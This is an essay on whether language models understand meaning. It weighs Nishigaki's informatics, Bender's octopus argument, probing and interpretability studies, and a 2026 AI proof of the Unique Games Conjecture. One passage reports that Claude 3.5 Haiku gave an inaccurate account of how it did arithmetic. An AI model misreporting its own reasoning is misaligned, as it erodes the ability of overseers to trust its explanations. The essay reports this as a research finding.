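People who say that a language model "only manipulates symbols" may mean any of three things:

1. Nothing matters to the model, so its words have no lived meaning for it.
2. Its internal states represent nothing in the world and only record which signs tend to go together.
3. It therefore can't do work that needs understanding.

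A reader can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a road map represents a town, although nothing matters to the map.

Nishigaki makes the claim about meaning throughout, from the early papers on autopoiesis to the 2026 interview. He made the claim about ability in the forecasts of AI Ethics (2019), and a weaker form of it in 2026, when he said that AI relies only on past data. He is less clear about representation. He comes closest to denying it in AI Ethics, which attributed the limits of language technology to a lack of symbol grounding. But his theory allows for representation. If pain is latent in the number 75DB, a machine's signs can carry a trace of something outside the machine, even though they mean nothing to it.

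### Does meaning need a living thing?

Fundamental informatics defines meaning in terms of living things, so even a great novel by a chatbot wouldn't count against the claim about lived meaning, and a chatbot's mistakes don't support it. The claim depends on whether the definition is a good one.

The definition does pick out a real difference. The hungry child in Nishigaki's interview will suffer without food, but a chatbot that produces the sentence "I'm hungry" is unaffected if everyone ignores it. Montesanti (2025), in *On the Edge of Understanding*, uses the linguistics of Saussure and Jakobson to draw a similar contrast between a human speaker, who "lives" language, and AI systems, which train themselves to recognise it mechanically.

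Tadahiro Taniguchi, an AI researcher then at Ritsumeikan University, begins a 2023 essay on language models with a crying baby. The cry is a sign, but the communication succeeds only because the mother works out what the baby wants and feeds it. Taniguchi holds that no sign has meaning by itself, and that words keep their meanings only because people constantly work to interpret one another, mostly without noticing. He adds that AI researchers tend to overlook this because they pick a task that supposedly needs understanding and test whether a program can do it, which leaves out whoever interprets the words.

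One objection is that "meaning" has other good uses. A woman who has never been to Texas and has no interest in it can still mean the city of Austin when she says "Austin", because she learned the name from people with some connection to the place. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot could inherit a name this way, but the answer doesn't seem to depend on whether it has a stake in Austin.

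The definition may also be using life as a stand-in for having needs. The arguments for it are mostly about needs, and living things are the only familiar examples of things that have them. A robot that had to find its own power and repair its own parts would be a harder case. Taniguchi draws on Nishigaki's theory but leaves this open. He wants future AI to make and interpret signs as an autonomous participant, which Nishigaki's theory doesn't allow for a machine.

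Paolucci (2025) goes further in *The myth of meaning*. He calls systems like ChatGPT "language-endowed machines", argues that they challenge traditional notions of meaning and subjectivity, and finds something machine-like in human beings too. Much human speech, such as a standard condolence, is indeed inherited phrasing that the speaker hardly thinks about, but someone offering condolences usually has some reason to care how the bereaved will take them.

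The definition seems reasonable as a way of talking about what matters to whom. But "this means nothing to the machine" does not imply "the machine has no information about the world", which is a separate claim that researchers can test.

### What the internal states represent

The best-known argument that language models learn nothing beyond text comes from Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington. Slides by Bender (2022) outline a thought experiment that she and Alexander Koller published in 2020. In it, an intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable between two people on separate islands. It sees only their signals but learns the patterns well enough to reply in one person's place. Then the other person meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick and can't help. In a later article, Bender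 (2024) argues that language pairs form with meaning, that language models get only the form, and that a model can't learn what isn't in its training data.

Unlike Nishigaki's argument, the octopus argument doesn't depend on whether the learner is alive. Its weakness is that the octopus has only the islanders' conversations to learn from. A current chatbot will give sensible advice about bears, presumably because many people have written about them, so the octopus may just have needed to overhear more conversation. That leaves open how much of the world a learner can recover from form alone.

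Sadao Kurohashi, director of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, takes a more favorable view of the models. In a spring 2025 interview, he calls understanding language the essence of AI. He explains that older language models treated each word as a bare symbol and could consider only the last two or three words. Neural networks give each word a position in a space of thousands of dimensions, where "apple" and "mandarin orange" are close together because they have much in common. Kurohashi calls this a "meaning space" and says it made handling the meanings of words possible.

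Closeness in this space is weaker evidence than it sounds. Words are near each other largely because people use them in similar contexts, so opposites like "hot" and "cold" are often close together too. The positions show that "apple" and "orange" are related, but not that either has anything to do with fruit. Kurohashi himself says that nobody clearly knows why the models' output is so natural, and that it is almost impossible to observe how a neural network processes information.

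Taniguchi has a theory of why text might reveal so much. He and his colleagues designed a naming game for robots. Two robots look at the same object, and each forms its own internal representation of it. One proposes a name, and the other accepts it with probability

min(1, *P*(its own representation | proposed name) / *P*(its own representation | current name))

The listener always accepts a proposed name that fits what it has seen better than its current name does. If the proposed name fits half as well, the listener accepts it half the time. The robots exchange only names, not observations, yet under certain conditions the names they settle on combine the observations of the whole group. Taniguchi hypothesizes that human language arose in a similar way. If so, language carries structure from what people have perceived, and a program that learns to predict text picks up some of that structure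 indirectly.

Taniguchi thinks this also shows how much the models depend on people. He compares them to children who consume what adults produce, and points to "AI cannibalism", the decline in performance when models train on text that other models wrote. The comparison fits a model from 2023 better than one that has also trained on problems with checkable answers, because checking the answers adds information that wasn't in anyone's text.

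Researchers can also look inside a model. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network of the same general type as a language model only on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board and flip their opponent's. They gave it no board or rules, but it learned to predict legal moves almost without error. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out the state of each square from the network's internal numbers. At best, the probe got under 2% of squares wrong, compared with about a quarter when the network was untrained.

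A probe might find a pattern that the network itself doesn't use. To rule this out, the researchers changed the network's internal numbers until the probe indicated a different disc on one square. The network then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. It had apparently built something that worked like a board and was using it to predict moves. The main limitation is that Othello is simple enough for a list of moves to contain everything about the position, whereas writing about a real place such as Texas leaves out nearly everything about it.

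Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a more readable stand-in for parts of the model, made up of "features" that each tend to become active for a recognisable topic, and traced how the features affected one another. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features connected with Texas became active and made the model more likely to give its answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features connected with California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This suggests that the model at least partly combined two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, although it also linked Dallas with Austin more directly.

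The model also used some of the same features when the researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. A record of which English words follow one another would not explain this overlap.

The method has serious limits. The stand-in is an approximation, people have to decide what each feature is about, and the researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also found that the model's explanation of its own arithmetic was wrong. It added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum and working out the last digit separately, but when they asked how it had done this, its answer described the school method of carrying the one.

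After these studies it is hard to maintain that the internal states represent nothing. Bender could reply that the Texas features track talk about Texas and not the place. Such talk usually reflects the place, because most people who write about Texas know something about it. The distinction still matters, because a model presumably has features for Atlantis as well, and nothing in the Dallas experiment gives it a way to check which of the two exists.

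This is also better evidence than a list of mistakes. Fujikawa (2025), an education researcher at Chiba University, examined hallucination and symbol grounding in generative AI as of December 2024. He found that errors others had cited as failures of grounding came from problems in processing Japanese, and he urged caution about applying the idea of grounding to children's learning. If wrong answers can have such ordinary causes, they are weak evidence of whether a model's words connect with the world. Right answers are weak evidence too, since a model may have seen the answer before.

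### The Unique Games Conjecture

That explanation can't account for a correct answer that nobody had written down. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from its AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026), the conjecture holds that it can be extremely hard to find even a poor approximate solution to a problem about satisfying several constraints at once.

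The conjecture concerns puzzles with many unknowns, each of which can take one of *k* values. Each constraint links two unknowns, and each value of one allows only one value of the other. If every constraint can be satisfied at once, the puzzle is easy to solve by trying each value for one unknown and following the links. It becomes difficult when some constraints have to fail. The conjecture is that for any small *ε* and *δ* there is a *k* for which it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some solution satisfies at least 1 − *ε* of the constraints from puzzles where no solution satisfies more than *δ*. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. If the conjecture is true, it is NP-hard even to distinguish puzzles where at least 99% of the constraints can be satisfied from puzzles where at most 1% can.

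The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for as long as her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, had known her. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the messages she sent him that night. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a very long and repetitive way of writing down a possible solution that lets a checker catch a false one by reading only a few symbols. The new code was neither the "long code" nor the "short code" that specialists already had. But Moshkovitz found the paper horribly written, full of irrelevant citations, and impossible to read without help from AI.

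The proof comes with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step of an argument. Six weeks later, Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that none of the AI results with such a certificate had needed a retraction, while several without one had.

Nishigaki's 2019 forecast was about conversation and novels, but its reasoning would also have ruled out this proof. He can give up the premise that such work requires lived meaning and still hold that a language model has none. Nothing about the proof suggests that the truth of the conjecture mattered to the program, as it did a great deal to Moshkovitz, who had always believed the conjecture and then saw a machine prove it first.

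The result also weakens the 2026 version of the argument. AI may rely only on past data in the sense that its training came before the proof, but it can evidently still produce something new.

Still, one would expect symbol manipulation to work best in mathematics. Lean checks each step without regard to its meaning, and a program can keep trying until a step passes. No such check exists for whether a job applicant with a two-year employment gap will be good at the job. So the proof refutes the general claim that a program that doesn't grasp meaning must lack ability, but it doesn't show how well a model will do at any particular task.

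The response to the new proofs fits Nishigaki's theory surprisingly well. Almost nobody had understood any of them when Aaronson wrote about them the following day, though one program had arranged the signs and another had confirmed that they were correct. In Nishigaki's terms, the proofs were machine information that people had yet to interpret. Aaronson expects the same of the Riemann hypothesis, where the AI proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code. He thinks mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which will probably take years.

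### What the sceptics get right

Aaronson meant the "stochastic parrots" in his title as a joke, but he had to add a note because many readers thought he was insulting the models. The phrase comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and colleagues, and describes a program that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. It has proved a poor guide to what such programs could achieve, though it can still be used to state the claim about lived meaning.

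In September 2026, Gebru and Bender published *Don't Be Fooled by This Summer of AI Hype* in MIT Technology Review. They argue that AI companies had spent months exaggerating what their products could do. They say experts found that the hacking incidents resulted from poor security and that the mathematical results were less original than they had seemed. The article appeared two weeks before the Unique Games proof, so it was about earlier results, and Moshkovitz's reaction makes it hard to extend the complaint about originality to that proof.

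Gebru and Bender's complaint about responsibility holds up better. They say that phrases like "rogue model" shift the blame for the company's actions onto its product. Nishigaki had the same worry in 2018. The complaint applies even if the software is powerful. If anything, a company bears more responsibility when it releases a program that can break into other people's computers.

Bender has another argument that the mathematics doesn't affect. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she says that people use the term as if it referred to a coherent set of technologies, when it doesn't. For example, a manager who buys a program for scoring job applications learns nothing about its quality from a proof that a different program produced, even if both are sold as AI.

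Nishigaki's co-author Kawashima took up generative AI in *生成AI社会* ("Generative AI Society", 2024), subtitled "From Disorderly Creativity to Ethical Creativity". Judging by the chapter titles, he takes the approach of AI Ethics in a new direction. The book again has a chapter on the essential difference between humans and machines, but it comes after one on what creativity is. Later chapters cover how people, technology and society change together, and then ethics.

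Creativity is a difficult place to draw the line because the answer again depends on the definition. The Unique Games proof qualifies if creativity means making something new and valuable, but no machine can ever be creative if that requires a living creator. Kawashima's ethical concerns don't depend on the answer, since a woman who loses a job to a biased hiring system has the same complaint whether or not it understood her application. The publisher's list of risks includes hiring systems that favour men, chatbots that repeat discriminatory remarks, and the use of artists' work as training data without permission.
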